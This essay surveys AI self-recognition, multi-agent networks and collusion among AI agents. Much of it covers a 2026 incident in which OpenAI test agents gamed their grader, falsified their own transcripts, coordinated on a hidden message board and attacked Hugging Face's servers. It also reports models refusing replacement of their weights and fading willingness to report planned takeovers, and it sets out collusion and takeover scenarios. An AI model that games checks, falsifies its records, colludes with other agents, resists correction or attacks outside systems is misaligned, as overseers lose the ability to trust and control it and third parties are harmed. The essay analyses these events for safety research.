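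Most models are bad at recognising their own writing. *Know Thyself?* (2025) tested ten models on texts of about 100 and 500 words. They identified which of the ten had written a text about 10% of the time, no better than chance. When asked only whether they had written a text themselves, most scored below 90%. If one text in ten was its own, a model could score 90% by always answering no. Models are better at telling AI writing from human writing. In *Can AI Recognize Its Own Reflection?* (2025), GPT-4, Claude and Gemini correctly classified at least 92% of ordinary AI-written answers, but that ability would not help a model tell its own copies from other AIs.

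Earlier results on whether models can recognise their own text were mixed, according to a review in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). Panickssery and colleagues found that models had some ability to do this, and that extra training could make them very good at it. Davidson and colleagues found that models had no consistent ability and instead chose the answer they considered best, whoever had written it. *The AI in the Mirror* (2025) adds that, in Panickssery's experiments, the better a model became at recognising its own text, the more it preferred that text, even where people would have rated the alternatives about equally.

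A model may not need to recognise a copy's work to favour it if the work is labelled. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) describes tests in which models favoured the name of whichever model they took themselves to be. In further tests in January 2026, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash preferred words for "me" to words such as "them" and "others". The effect sizes ranged from about 10 to 39, where psychologists usually call 0.8 large. These figures exaggerate the strength of the preference, because an effect size is a difference divided by the spread of the answers, and a model's answers can vary very little between runs. But the results still suggest that a company should not tell an AI checker whose work it is checking.

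In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) tested whether a model's idea of what "I" refers to changes how it treats its copies. They trained versions of five open-weight models, each to identify with one of five things: its weights, the running instance, the model family, its goal or its preferences. Each version learned from 1,200 short questions and answers, which stated what the model was and when it would end but expressed no wishes or values. They then put each version in hypothetical situations, usually 64 times each, and had it choose among fixed options. They asked about a "deployment", meaning a running system together with its weights, memory, goal and preferences.

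| What the model learned to identify with | Called an identical deployment itself | Accepted replacement by an identical deployment | Accepted replacement by an unrelated deployment | Approved an extra copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No such training | Under 1% | 47% | 58% | 15% |
| Weights | 70% | 74% | 18% | 53% |
| Model family | 39% | 74% | 28% | 42% |
| Goal | 80% | 95% | 52% | 43% |
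| Preferences | 83% | 84% | 13% | 45% |
| Running instance | 0% | 11% | 5% | 24% |

Without this training, the models almost never regarded an identical deployment as themselves, and they accepted an unrelated replacement slightly more often than an identical one. Whether a model favours its copies therefore seems to depend on what developers teach it about itself, often unintentionally. The trained versions also approved 13% to 29% of proposals to copy an unrelated deployment, so part of the rise in the last column reflects a greater tolerance of copying in general.

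A model that identifies with its weights would be easier to stop in one place and might be harder to withdraw altogether. It accepts the shutdown of one instance more readily, because the same weights survive elsewhere. But when a maintainer proposed to replace the weights and delete every copy, models trained to identify with their weights refused more often than the untrained models, by 45 percentage points.

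The pattern also held when the models were asked about building a successor. In 96% of cases, the original models chose a successor that would follow the operator. Versions that identified with their family, goal or preferences made the successor a continuation of themselves in 43% to 48% of cases. But Hao and Ho measured choices in imaginary situations, and no model had tools or access to its own weights. They also trained each version only once. The results show that a few plain statements can change what a model says it would do, but the study didn't test how an agent would act if it could copy itself.

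### One leak and one recall

All the instances come from one file. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Someone who stole the file would get the skills of the entire workforce without paying for the training, though running many instances would still take a lot of hardware. With 1% of the hardware in the 150,000-instance example, a thief could run 1,500 instances. The developer could not recall these copies, because they would be on machines it does not control.

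Within its own data centres, the operator can retrain the model once and load the new weights into every instance, or withdraw the model and stop them all. No employer has that kind of control over 150,000 people. But retraining can also introduce a new flaw into every instance at once, so it is safer to try the new version on a small share of them first.

The greater difficulty may be the willingness to withdraw the model. If its instances do most of a company's work, withdrawing it would halt most of that work at once. Keeping other models ready reduces the disruption because work can shift to them, as it did when OpenAI restricted Astra. An older model is a safe substitute only if it does not have the same flaw, and a developer may pass the flaw on by training each model partly on the previous one's outputs.

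## Networks of specialised agents

A company might want a financial analysis of a competitor that no single AI agent can produce. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes how four agents could produce it together. Agent A coordinates the work and divides it up. Agent B searches for market news and company filings. Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D, which can run code, works out the trends from the figures and the news. Agent A then combines the results into a report.

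A network of specialised agents can do what no single member can because the members have different skills and each one's output becomes another's input. An agent doesn't need to know what the whole job is for. Even the coordinator only has to know how to divide the job and which agent is good at each part.

Agents could do the same work without a coordinator by paying each other for parts of it. Suppose the company offers $5 for the report. An agent that writes reports takes the job and pays $2 to an agent that analyses trends. The analyst buys the figures for $0.80 from an agent that reads documents, which buys the filings for $0.20 from an agent that searches. Each agent deals only with its own customer and supplier, so nobody needs a plan for the whole job. If another document reader offers the same figures for $0.50, the analyst can switch without telling the company or the writer.

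For a network of specialised agents to work, the agents have to be able to find one another, describe tasks and pay each other. Shared technical standards already help with some of this. The Model Context Protocol connects agents to tools and data, and Agent2Agent connects them to each other. Tomašev and colleagues expect the cost of such connections to determine how dense the network becomes. They also think a network could suddenly become much more capable if someone introduced a coordinator that was better at matching tasks to agents.

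Central coordination might scale better among AIs than among people. A human manager can talk to only a few subordinates, so large companies need layers of management. Genewein and colleagues point out that an AI chief executive could communicate with every employee directly.

### Services, patchworks and societies

The idea that superintelligence could take this form is older than today's chatbots. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), a model in which many AI services together have general intelligence. Each service does a bounded task, such as translating a text, and then stops. A superintelligent translator might draw on a deep knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry, but its developers would have optimised it to spend all of its computing power on the translation. The collection is general because it includes services that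 develop new ones when a customer needs something that no existing service can do.

In this model, recursive self-improvement happens in the research process. AI tools help to make better AI tools, and no system has to rewrite itself. Drexler concluded that very capable services would arrive before general agents, and that people would then have little reason to build a risky self-modifying agent. As evidence, he noted that companies already sold translation, search and image recognition as services, and that programmers had long built complex software from simpler components. This is good evidence that the approach is practical, but weaker evidence about which kind of system would eventually be the most capable. Drexler also warned that services could help malicious people, and that researchers needed to study how a collection of services might come to behave like an agent.

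Under the narrower patchwork AGI hypothesis, AGI may first appear in a network of agents that each fall short of it. Tomašev and colleagues argue that AI models have uneven abilities, and may reason at doctoral level on one problem but make an embarrassing mistake on an easier one. Agents with different tools and instructions could fill each other's gaps. They also argue that most tasks don't need the most advanced model, so businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough.

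The argument from uneven abilities has weakened since December 2025, when Tomašev and colleagues put the limit for most models at software tasks that take a person less than three hours. Genewein and colleagues cite a more recent project in which AI translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. The cost argument has held up better, because even if one model could do everything, a company that sorts invoices would have no reason to pay for a system that can prove theorems.

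In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026), Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas call the picture of superintelligence as a single enormous mind "almost certainly wrong". They consider intelligence social by nature and expect its next great increase to come from billions of people interacting with even more AI agents.

Part of their evidence comes from reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. In an earlier study, the team found that the chains of thought of two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, resembled a debate between different points of view, with questions and corrections. Nobody had trained the models to do this, and amplifying the debate improved their accuracy. This supports the value of debate, but because the debate took place within one model, it could equally mean that a single system can get many of the benefits of a group by itself.

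The rest of the evidence is historical. Primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups, and language let people build on what earlier generations had learned. Writing and bureaucracy then let institutions do things that no member understood. Evans and colleagues give the example of a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding their role in the wider economy. But our ancestors had few ways to become more capable besides cooperating, whereas AI developers can also improve the individual system, as Yudkowsky stressed in the debate with Hanson. The history therefore makes it plausible that a superintelligence would be a network of many agents, but it doesn't make a single-system superintelligence unlikely.

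### Would one general agent do better?

Many of Drexler's critics expected integrated systems to overtake modular ones. In 2016 the writer Gwern Branwen had argued that AI agents would outperform tools that only advise, because agents can choose what to compute, which data to gather and what to try next. Readers of the CAIS report applied this argument to services. Some added that developers often get better results by training a whole system on the outcome than by building each part separately. On this view, companies would start with modular systems and replace them with integrated ones as data and computing power grew.

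Teams also lose information that a single agent keeps. A single agent has everything it has read and done in one memory, while team members have to compress what they know into messages (Kim, Gu et al., 2025, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*).

Buyers may prefer a general agent to a network of specialised services. Someone who wants to make money may not know which services to order, and would pay more for an agent that could take the goal and work out the steps. An army might want a single system that tracks the whole battle, because passing decisions along a chain of services takes time.

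Ngo (2019), in *Comments on CAIS*, took a position between the two sides. He agreed that services would become superhuman in many ways before any single AI did, but thought Drexler underestimated how far the services would converge into something like one agent with its own goals. If he is right, CAIS might describe early AI development well but its most dangerous stage poorly.

Since 2019, AI has developed partly contrary to Drexler's expectations. A month after his report came out, OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2, an early general-purpose language model. One model can now translate, write code and analyse accounts, tasks for which a reader of the report might have expected separately built systems. In 2023 Drexler acknowledged that he had expected more specialised systems, and that language models might make general agents easier to develop than he had thought.

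Other parts of the forecast have held up well. Businesses commonly give a general model a bounded task with its own instructions and tools, so it works much like a service. AI companies are also automating their research one kind of task at a time. According to Genewein and colleagues, specialisation in today's groups of agents is often superficial, and the gains from using a group often come from the agents working in parallel.

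An agent network could have thousands of owners but rely on only a few models. Its members would then share blind spots, as copies of one model do, and a developer could disable many of them at once by withdrawing a popular model.

### How much faster a group can work

The computer architect Gene Amdahl described a basic limit on parallel work in 1967. Let p be the fraction of a task that a group can split up, and n the number of agents. The remaining fraction, 1 − p, has to happen in sequence, so extra agents cannot shorten it. If one agent takes one unit of time, n agents take (1 − p) + p/n. So:

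Speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

| Share of the work that is parallel | 10 agents | 100 agents | 1,000 agents | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 9.9 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 91 times | 100 times |

A network of 1,000 agents can do work that is 90% parallelisable about 10 times faster than a single agent, and work that is 99% parallelisable about 91 times faster. In the 90% case, the first 100 agents provide nearly all the gain.

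The formula assumes that agents lose no efficiency by working together. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) adds an efficiency factor, E, so that n agents count as only n × E. If E is 0.5, ten agents complete a task that is 90% parallel 3.6 times as fast as one agent, instead of 5.3 times. With 1,000 agents, the same loss reduces the speed-up only from 9.9 to 9.8, because the sequential part already takes up most of the time.

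However, a group may become less efficient as it grows, because more pairs of agents may need to communicate. Eight agents form 28 pairs, 32 form 496, and 1,000 form almost half a million. Sending everything through a coordinator reduces the number of connections to one per member, but the whole group may then have to wait for the coordinator.

People can also limit how fast a network of agents works. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) models human judgement as the part of a job that can't be divided among agents. If decisions that only people can make take up 10% of the work, adding agents can't make the job go more than ten times faster. The model is theoretical, and that share would shrink if people delegated more decisions.

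Amdahl's law limits how fast a group can finish one job, because adding members doesn't speed up the steps that must be done in sequence. A network that handles a million unrelated jobs can increase its total output without this limit. But the threshold for superintelligence that Genewein and colleagues set involves tens of thousands of experts working on a single problem, so the limit applies.

Long chains of work are also fragile. *Grounded Scaling* (Ding and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that buys supplies in six steps, from finding suppliers to checking the delivery. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, the whole chain succeeds only 53% of the time. At 80% per step, it succeeds 26% of the time. The calculation assumes failures are independent and the agent never retries. If a checker caught nine in ten failures, never rejected good work and allowed one retry per step, each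 90% step would succeed 98% of the time and the whole chain 89%.

### What experiments have found

Kim and colleagues made the broadest comparison so far. They tested single agents and four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In one kind of team, the agents worked separately and a program pooled their answers. The other three had a coordinator, discussion, or both. The table gives average success rates for single agents, and how much higher or lower the rates were for teams.

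| Task | Single agent's success rate | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Computer administration and similar tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game *Minecraft* | 57% | −39% | −70% |

Averaged over all the tasks and kinds of team, teams performed 0.3% worse than single agents. They did best at financial analysis, a job similar to the one in DeepMind's example, because different agents could study filings, news and operations at the same time. In *Minecraft*, a single agent could make a wall by looking up the recipe, arranging the materials and crafting it. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although neither job needed a separate agent.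 Teams tended to help less when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time, although office tasks were a mild exception.

The study used models from 2025, and its teams were small. Teams and single agents had the same total number of steps, but the teams used more tokens because their agents exchanged messages, so extra computing may explain part of their gains.

In the paper, agents that worked separately amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a coordinator that checked their work. These figures are estimates of how much extra work the failures caused, based on records of what the agents did. The share of tasks that ended in failure rose much less, to roughly 1.1 to 1.3 times the rate for a single agent.

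Training agents to cooperate can improve their results. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model to work as an organisation with a chief executive and up to eight specialists. All the agents had the same weights, and the training rewarded them for their joint result. The organisation scored 39.0% on a test of difficult mathematical proofs, compared with 23.8% for a single agent. It did better on 12 of 16 tests, with an average gain of 3.6 percentage points, but was no better at coding.

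A single agent that could write as many tokens as the whole organisation achieved about four fifths of the gain. The organisation's clearest advantage was speed, since the researchers estimated that it reached similar scores in about a third of the time. When two other models used the same set-up without this training, their scores fell on 12 of the 16 tests. Experiments with untrained teams may therefore underestimate what agents could do after learning to work together.

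Even on work that is easy to divide, real teams can fall short of Amdahl's limit. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) tested teams of up to five agents on sets of 20 small programming tasks. When 18 of the tasks were independent, teams worked about 2.2 times as fast as one agent, significantly below the limit. The shortfall came mainly from GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. When 16 of the tasks depended on each other, adding agents brought almost no gain.

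Whether parallel agents save time also depends on the size of the job. In *Parallel AI Agent Collaboration as Graph-Structured Distributed Block Optimization* (2026), parallel agents cut the estimated time for repairing a program with 32 parts from 15.3 minutes to 4.1, at about twice the input cost. With only four parts, they took 3.5 minutes, compared with 2.4 for a single agent.

Larger groups have produced mixed results. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), Wu, Liang and Hu had between 1 and 32 agents build web applications. The number of tokens per agent was lowest at about eight agents and then rose, which they attribute to coordination overhead. Tokens per agent is a weak measure of efficiency because it ignores the applications' quality. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026) reports no significant change in quality when self-organising groups grew from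 64 agents to 256, but the smaller groups already scored 0.96 out of 1, so the tasks left little room for improvement. At 256, about 45% of the agents chose to do nothing.

Extra agents are also less useful when they repeat each other's ideas. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) offers a way to estimate, from a small trial, how many agents in a group contribute independent evidence. In some groups that number levels off as agents are added, while in others it keeps growing.

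Zarov and colleagues report that, at the largest scale, OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once in the group that produced its final proof on the Navier–Stokes problem. A very large group can evidently work on one hard problem, although the proof may have needed fewer agents.

OpenAI's group had a single operator, and the experiments tested teams that researchers had set up for a shared task. A market of separately owned agents might do worse, because its members would have reasons to hide information or overcharge. But it could draw on a much wider range of skills and tools.

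### No single owner, plan or list of members

An agent network is hard to contain mainly because nobody is in charge of all of it. If a regulator shut down the agent that writes financial reports, the company would lose its $5 report, but the analyst, the document reader and the searcher would go on working for other customers. The agents' owners might live in different countries and never have heard of one another, and each could switch off only their own agent.

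There may also be no overall plan to inspect. In the price-based version of the example, the nearest thing to a plan is four purchases, each recorded in a different place. If the finished report helped someone to commit fraud, investigators would find it hard to say which agent or owner was responsible.

The network's membership also changes, as agents join when there is work and leave when other agents undercut them. Evans and colleagues describe agents that copy themselves to work on parts of a task and then merge the results. A list of members could therefore be out of date before anyone finished checking it.

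A network with many members has many potential informants. In safety tests by Zarov and colleagues, agents almost always refused to take part in harmful actions, and none joined a cyberattack or took control from people. But as training went on, they became less likely to report a planned takeover or cyberattack to humans. Zarov and colleagues suspect this was because training never rewarded outside reporting, though they did not test that explanation.

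Some members of the network may be human. Evans and colleagues call mixed groups of people and AIs "centaurs", and give examples such as one person directing many agents or one AI serving many people. Tomašev and colleagues, by contrast, describe a network that sets the goals and coordinates the work itself, hiring people only for narrow expert tasks or physical jobs. They would still count this network as a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense.

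A network of AIs could pay someone $20 to photograph a warehouse or telephone a supplier, and that person might not know that the customer was a network of AIs or how the information would be used. Tomašev and colleagues propose keeping agent markets inside sandboxes, with human checks on what comes out. Those checks would have to cover job offers too, because an agent could hire someone to make a phone call that the sandbox prevents it from making itself.

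## How separate AIs come to cooperate

The agents that produced the $5 report cooperated without planning to, because each sold something to the next. A coalition is more deliberate. Its members need a shared interest, a channel for making arrangements, and a reason to trust each other to do their part.

Trust is often the hardest part of cooperation to establish. Suppose two AIs check each other's work and must each decide whether to report the other's mistakes. If both keep quiet, each scores 3 points. If both report, each scores 1. If only one reports, it scores 5 and the other scores 0. In a single round, each AI does better by reporting whatever the other does, so both report and score 1 instead of 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

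Repetition can change the result. Let q be the probability that another round follows the current one, and suppose each AI keeps quiet until the other reports it, then reports every time. Keeping quiet throughout is worth 3 + 3q + 3q² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − q). Reporting now is worth 5 points at once and 1 point in every later round. So keeping quiet pays if:

3/(1 − q) ≥ 5 + q/(1 − q), or q ≥ 1/2

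Cooperation between two AIs holds if they expect at least an even chance of meeting again. If an operator starts an AI afresh for every task and gives it a new partner each time, its chance of meeting the same partner again is about zero.

Cooperation can also depend on an outside enforcer or on the members' ability to inspect one another. The members may also be disposed to help because their training rewarded helping. That disposition seems to have mattered a great deal in July 2026.

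### A shared problem

On ExploitGym, each of OpenAI's agents had to exploit a specified flaw in a piece of software and extract a secret string as proof. Some of the tasks seem to have been impossible, since OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An agent with an impossible task could pass only by cheating. A general way to cheat would help every other agent in the same position, and no agent lost anything when another passed.

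The agents sent each other messages through the shared store of software packages, which OpenAI had not meant them to use that way. Agents had already done this during training. In May, one that lacked a file left a note there: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the store on 6 July, which erased the old messages, but within about two days agents had started two new boards. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool, and believes that this training led them to improvise other channels. In rare cases, the training then rewarded them for doing so.

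The main board began on 8 July, when an agent that had concluded its task was impossible asked for ideas. Agents posted 1,188 messages in the first three hours. Within hours they had also worked out how to produce the correct string for any task. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI's automatic grader checked only the string, so the agents could have submitted it and received full marks. But the agents had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the grader would also check their records to see how they had got the answer. They spent most of the next few days trying to defeat that second check.

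The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in how the grader worked, and 89 in finding solutions or other agents' records. Learning about the grader was the main motive for about 60%, and finding solutions or records was the main motive for about 30%. OpenAI gives more weight to the search for solutions in its account.

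### A coordinator without authority

The agent that started the board was running out of budget. About ten hours later, PHASEONE[big] arrived with the same task and much more budget left, and the founder passed its notes to the newcomer. PHASEONE[big] then assigned other agents to work on altering the programs they had to attack, tampering with the records of their own actions, and interfering with the grader.

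PHASEONE[big] sent out a tenth of the assignments itself, but its influence went further because agents passed on parts of their work to others. Investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work that traced back to it. It could not pay, punish or dismiss anyone, but a bigger budget than most, a good set of notes and a plan were enough to get hundreds of agents to take its orders.

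The founder had asked the board for Hugging Face login details, but another agent found some, and other agents led the later stages of the attack. Stopping PHASEONE[big] on 10 July would therefore probably not have prevented it.

Early on 11 July, about 20% of the agents active on the board were taking part in the attack. After one of them showed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers, the share rose within hours to more than 90%. Only 25 of the 100 agents in the sample mentioned an assignment or a division of labour as a reason for joining. At least one agent refused because it considered the attack malicious. Another acknowledged that the attack was outside its task but went ahead: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

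### Agents that risked their own tasks

Some of the group's experiments were likely to make the agent that ran them fail its own task. PHASEONE[big] appointed recruiters to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to volunteer. One agent, KAM1196A, agreed and then tried to put the experiment off for two hours. A recruiter urged it to keep its commitment because the result would help hundreds of others, and KAM1196A seems to have run the experiment. Another agent ended its run with a very large budget left after others told it to sacrifice itself.

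Wijk and colleagues saw little free-riding among agents whose runs were about to end, which the prisoner's dilemma does not explain. By its logic, such an agent should take what it can from the board and contribute nothing, because nobody can return the favour or punish a refusal.

Agents made the sacrifice partly because they often had little to lose. Those that had seen the correct string in the wrong way believed that the grader would fail them whatever they did. An agent called 49903, which proposed one of the risky experiments, set up its own version but removed it minutes before submitting because it judged the danger to its task too great.

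Self-interest explains only part of this cooperation. Agents shared discoveries that were no longer useful to them, and 21 of the 100 agents sampled gave helping their peers or the group as a reason for joining the attack. This attitude most likely came from OpenAI's training in collaboration. About 95% of the agents involved were instances of one unreleased model, so they may also have been helping copies of themselves, but the investigation did not test whether this affected their behavior.

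How to contain a coalition of AIs depends partly on whether its members cooperate out of self-interest or from a disposition to help. An operator could break up a self-interested coalition by making betrayal more rewarding than cooperation. That might not work on agents that help one another even when doing so leaves them worse off. But if training produced the disposition, the developer may be able to remove it with further training, provided this doesn't make the agents useless as colleagues.

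### Vetoes and signatures

The agents often got in each other's way. Some overwrote files that others were using, and one complained that somebody had changed its work after it had told everyone not to. They developed simple rules that used words such as HOLD and VETO and named an owner for each piece of shared equipment.

The rules sometimes worked. One agent asked the board for objections to its plan to email a real researcher and request access to a dataset. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person into giving access), and the first agent obeyed. In another case, an agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for vetoes, and went ahead when none arrived.

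Anyone could post under any name, so agents could impersonate one another. After one did so by accident on 13 July, others began to sign their messages cryptographically. At least 19 agents published keys, and the board received 429 signed messages that day, though at least one agent acted on a signature without checking it. The agents went from a first call for help to signed orders in less than five days.

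### When the coordinators' runs ended

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment, including all the central coordinators that Wijk and colleagues had identified in the attack. The investigators think an outside process ended the runs, since the agents had not expected to run out of budget together. Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply and had already died down when the company locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

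This could mean the coalition depended on its leaders. But many ordinary members stopped at the same time, and the attack had found little that would help anyone trick the grader. The incident does not show which of these mattered most.

The coalition's methods outlasted its members. After 13 July, a later set of agents found the board and adopted the signing scheme from the messages there. To end a coalition of this kind, an operator has to stop its members and remove its shared records. Even that had not been enough on 6 July. The messages were gone, but the model had already learned to look for such channels.

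### What the investigators could see

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long, and estimated that these covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. This was too much for them to read, so agents running GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis. Those agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that it misled them.

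The record-keeping had also failed, because agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. The investigators found only small, obvious tests and might have missed more skilful falsifications. They could not question the unreleased model that did most of the work, and OpenAI set the dates and had the right to remove confidential details from the published report. The counts of agents and messages are therefore more reliable than the accounts of motives. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI's report also left out the exact prompt, which might have shown whether the instructions encouraged the agents to be so persistent.

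### A warning or a broken sandbox?

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, said in the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Ajeya Cotra* that the incident "might be the clearest warning shot we ever get". Cotra compared it with the cheating that was publicly known six months earlier, when single agents edited tests or looked up answers, and judged that AI had since moved more than halfway from that cheating to a takeover that starts inside an AI company. The agents made little effort to deceive people because they were trying to fool a grader. Agents that did try to deceive people might leave much less evidence.

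Many security engineers saw an ordinary failure of isolation. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, argues that OpenAI put agents in separate containers and then gave them all access to one shared service connected to the internet. Engineers have known for decades that they should expect a sandbox to fail and limit the damage in advance. In Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026), the security executive Aviv Nahum blamed "preventable security mistakes" for this incident and a similar one at Anthropic, and rejected the idea of an "autonomous rebellion". That article appeared three weeks before the investigators published their findings, so Nahum could not have considered what they found about sacrifices and falsified records. Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026) calls the incident a major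 security failure that also has much broader implications.

The engineers are right that these agents would never have met if they had been properly isolated. But poor isolation does not explain why they chose to cooperate once they met, or why they gave up their own chances for the group. OpenAI has evidence that circumstances mattered. When it later ran ExploitGym with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. OpenAI described the incident as the result of a "rare and unexpected confluence of events".

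It is hard to call the communication itself rare, since agents had been leaving each other notes since May. OpenAI also found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication rose sharply during one of the training runs that produced the main model. Better isolation would have prevented this coalition, but it would not have reduced the models' tendency to form coalitions.

### Drexler's case for diverse systems

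The July agents had nearly everything in common, including, for the most part, their weights. AIs from different developers, with different goals, might find it much harder to cooperate. Drexler based a safety proposal on this idea in *Reframing Superintelligence* and developed it in a 2022 essay, *Applying Superintelligence Without Collusion*.

Suppose people want a superintelligent system to design a new power station but don't trust it. They could ask several systems for designs and have others look for faults. A dangerous design would get through only if every system that noticed the danger kept quiet. If ten checkers each had an independent 20% chance of exposing it, all ten would stay silent only 11% of the time. With 30 checkers, the figure would be about 0.1%.

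Real checkers would not be fully independent, so Drexler's argument depends on their setup. People could train the systems differently, give them different information and reward them for finding each other's faults. Each system would have a limited role and keep no memory of earlier tasks, so it could not build a relationship with the others or hold them to a promise. In prisoner's dilemma terms, Drexler wants to raise the reward for reporting and bring q close to zero. Collusion between diverse systems would then be fragile, because one defector could ruin it.

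The July incident shows what happens without these precautions. Wijk and colleagues searched all the agents' transcripts for any that thought about alerting a human, and found between three and six, none of which tried. If each of the 1,300 agents had independently had even a 0.5% chance of reporting the others, the chance of no reports would have been about 0.15%. So the large number of agents gave no protection. But nearly all of them ran on the same model, had the same aim and could talk freely for days, and nobody had offered them a reward for reporting or an obvious way to do it. The result counts against assuming that at least one AI in a large group will alert a human, but not against Drexler's design, which nobody had tried.

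### Deals that leave people out

Yudkowsky expects such designs to fail against superintelligences. In *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of reasons he thinks AI is likely to kill everyone, he argues that 20 superintelligences with different goals would naturally cooperate with each other and leave humanity out. He argues that people could not join them because people could not reliably predict a superintelligence's behavior from its code.

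In one example, an AI that designs tiny machines secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, and a second AI that checks the designs secretly wants to fill it with paperclips. The designer could commit itself to giving half the universe to any checker that approves its designs. A checker intelligent enough to verify this commitment would gain by approving a dangerous design, and the two would never need to exchange a message about it. Alternatively, the designer could hide a new AI in the design, where only a superhuman checker would notice it, and that AI would divide the universe fairly between them.

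Mathematics gives this idea some support. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bárász, Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2014) studies programs that can read each other's code before they choose. One of them, FairBot, cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate even if different people wrote their code in different ways, and a program that always betrays its partner cannot exploit FairBot. Because the programs can inspect each other's code, they can cooperate in a single round, without the threat of punishment in later ones.

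The proofs work for short, readable programs. A modern model consists of billions of numbers or more, and nobody knows how to prove from them what it will do. AIs owned by rival companies would not normally have access to each other's weights either. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether AIs will be able to verify each other's commitments before people can verify them. Until AIs can do so, Drexler's precautions could make collusion much harder. Yudkowsky's argument is strongest for systems far beyond today's, which are also the ones people would most want to check.

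In his reply to Drexler's essay, Yudkowsky also objected that AIs that watch each other for deception have to think about minds, opponents and lies, subjects he wanted an AI to know as little as possible about. He thought it safer, though still likely to end in disaster, to build one system that thought only about a narrow engineering problem, with an alarm that went off if it began to think about minds. An AI needs to know a great deal about these subjects to judge whether another AI is lying, but little for some other checks, such as looking for errors in a calculation.

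### A treaty between rivals

*AI 2027*, the 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes how AIs in rival countries might strike a deal. In one of its two endings, the United States and China each rely on a superintelligence that secretly does not share its makers' goals. An arms race brings the countries close to war, and the AIs propose a peace treaty. Under the treaty, both countries will replace their systems with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, whose official purpose is to enforce the treaty for the benefit of humanity. The two AIs secretly build it to serve a compromise between their own goals, and it later kills nearly everyone.

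The AIs in this story have a shared interest in cooperating, because each prefers a guaranteed share of the world's resources to a war it might lose. They can negotiate through the diplomats. Trust is harder to establish, because each AI has to be sure that Consensus-1 will keep to the bargain, and the equipment needed to check this is too complex to build in secret. The AIs therefore persuade the two governments to build it for them.

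This scenario identifies a point at which people could still prevent the deal, though it is not evidence that any of this will happen. Two AIs that cannot verify each other's promises on their own need people to build a way to do so. Governments could refuse to let their AIs design a common successor, or insist on verification methods that people understand, although either would be hard if the alternative seemed to be war.

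In the other ending, the American AI is aligned with its overseers and the Chinese one is not. The Chinese AI helps the Americans against its own government in exchange for resources in distant space. People can therefore benefit from a deal with a misaligned AI if they have something to offer and a trustworthy AI to negotiate for them. Whether a bargain between AIs would serve people in general depends on how the AIs are aligned.

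### Experiments on collusion

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and fellow economists tested whether simple AIs learn to collude over prices. They put pricing programs in a simulated market, where the programs learned by trial and error. The programs could not send messages and had no instruction to cooperate. With two sellers, profits rose on average about 85% of the way from the competitive level to the level a monopolist would earn. With three sellers the figure was 64%, and with four it was 56%.

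The programs had learned something like the strategy that sustains cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. When the researchers forced one of them to cut its price, the other cut its own, and both then gradually returned to the higher price. The fall from 85% to 56% supports Drexler's view that collusion gets harder as the number of participants grows. But four sellers still kept more than half of the possible gain without being able to communicate.

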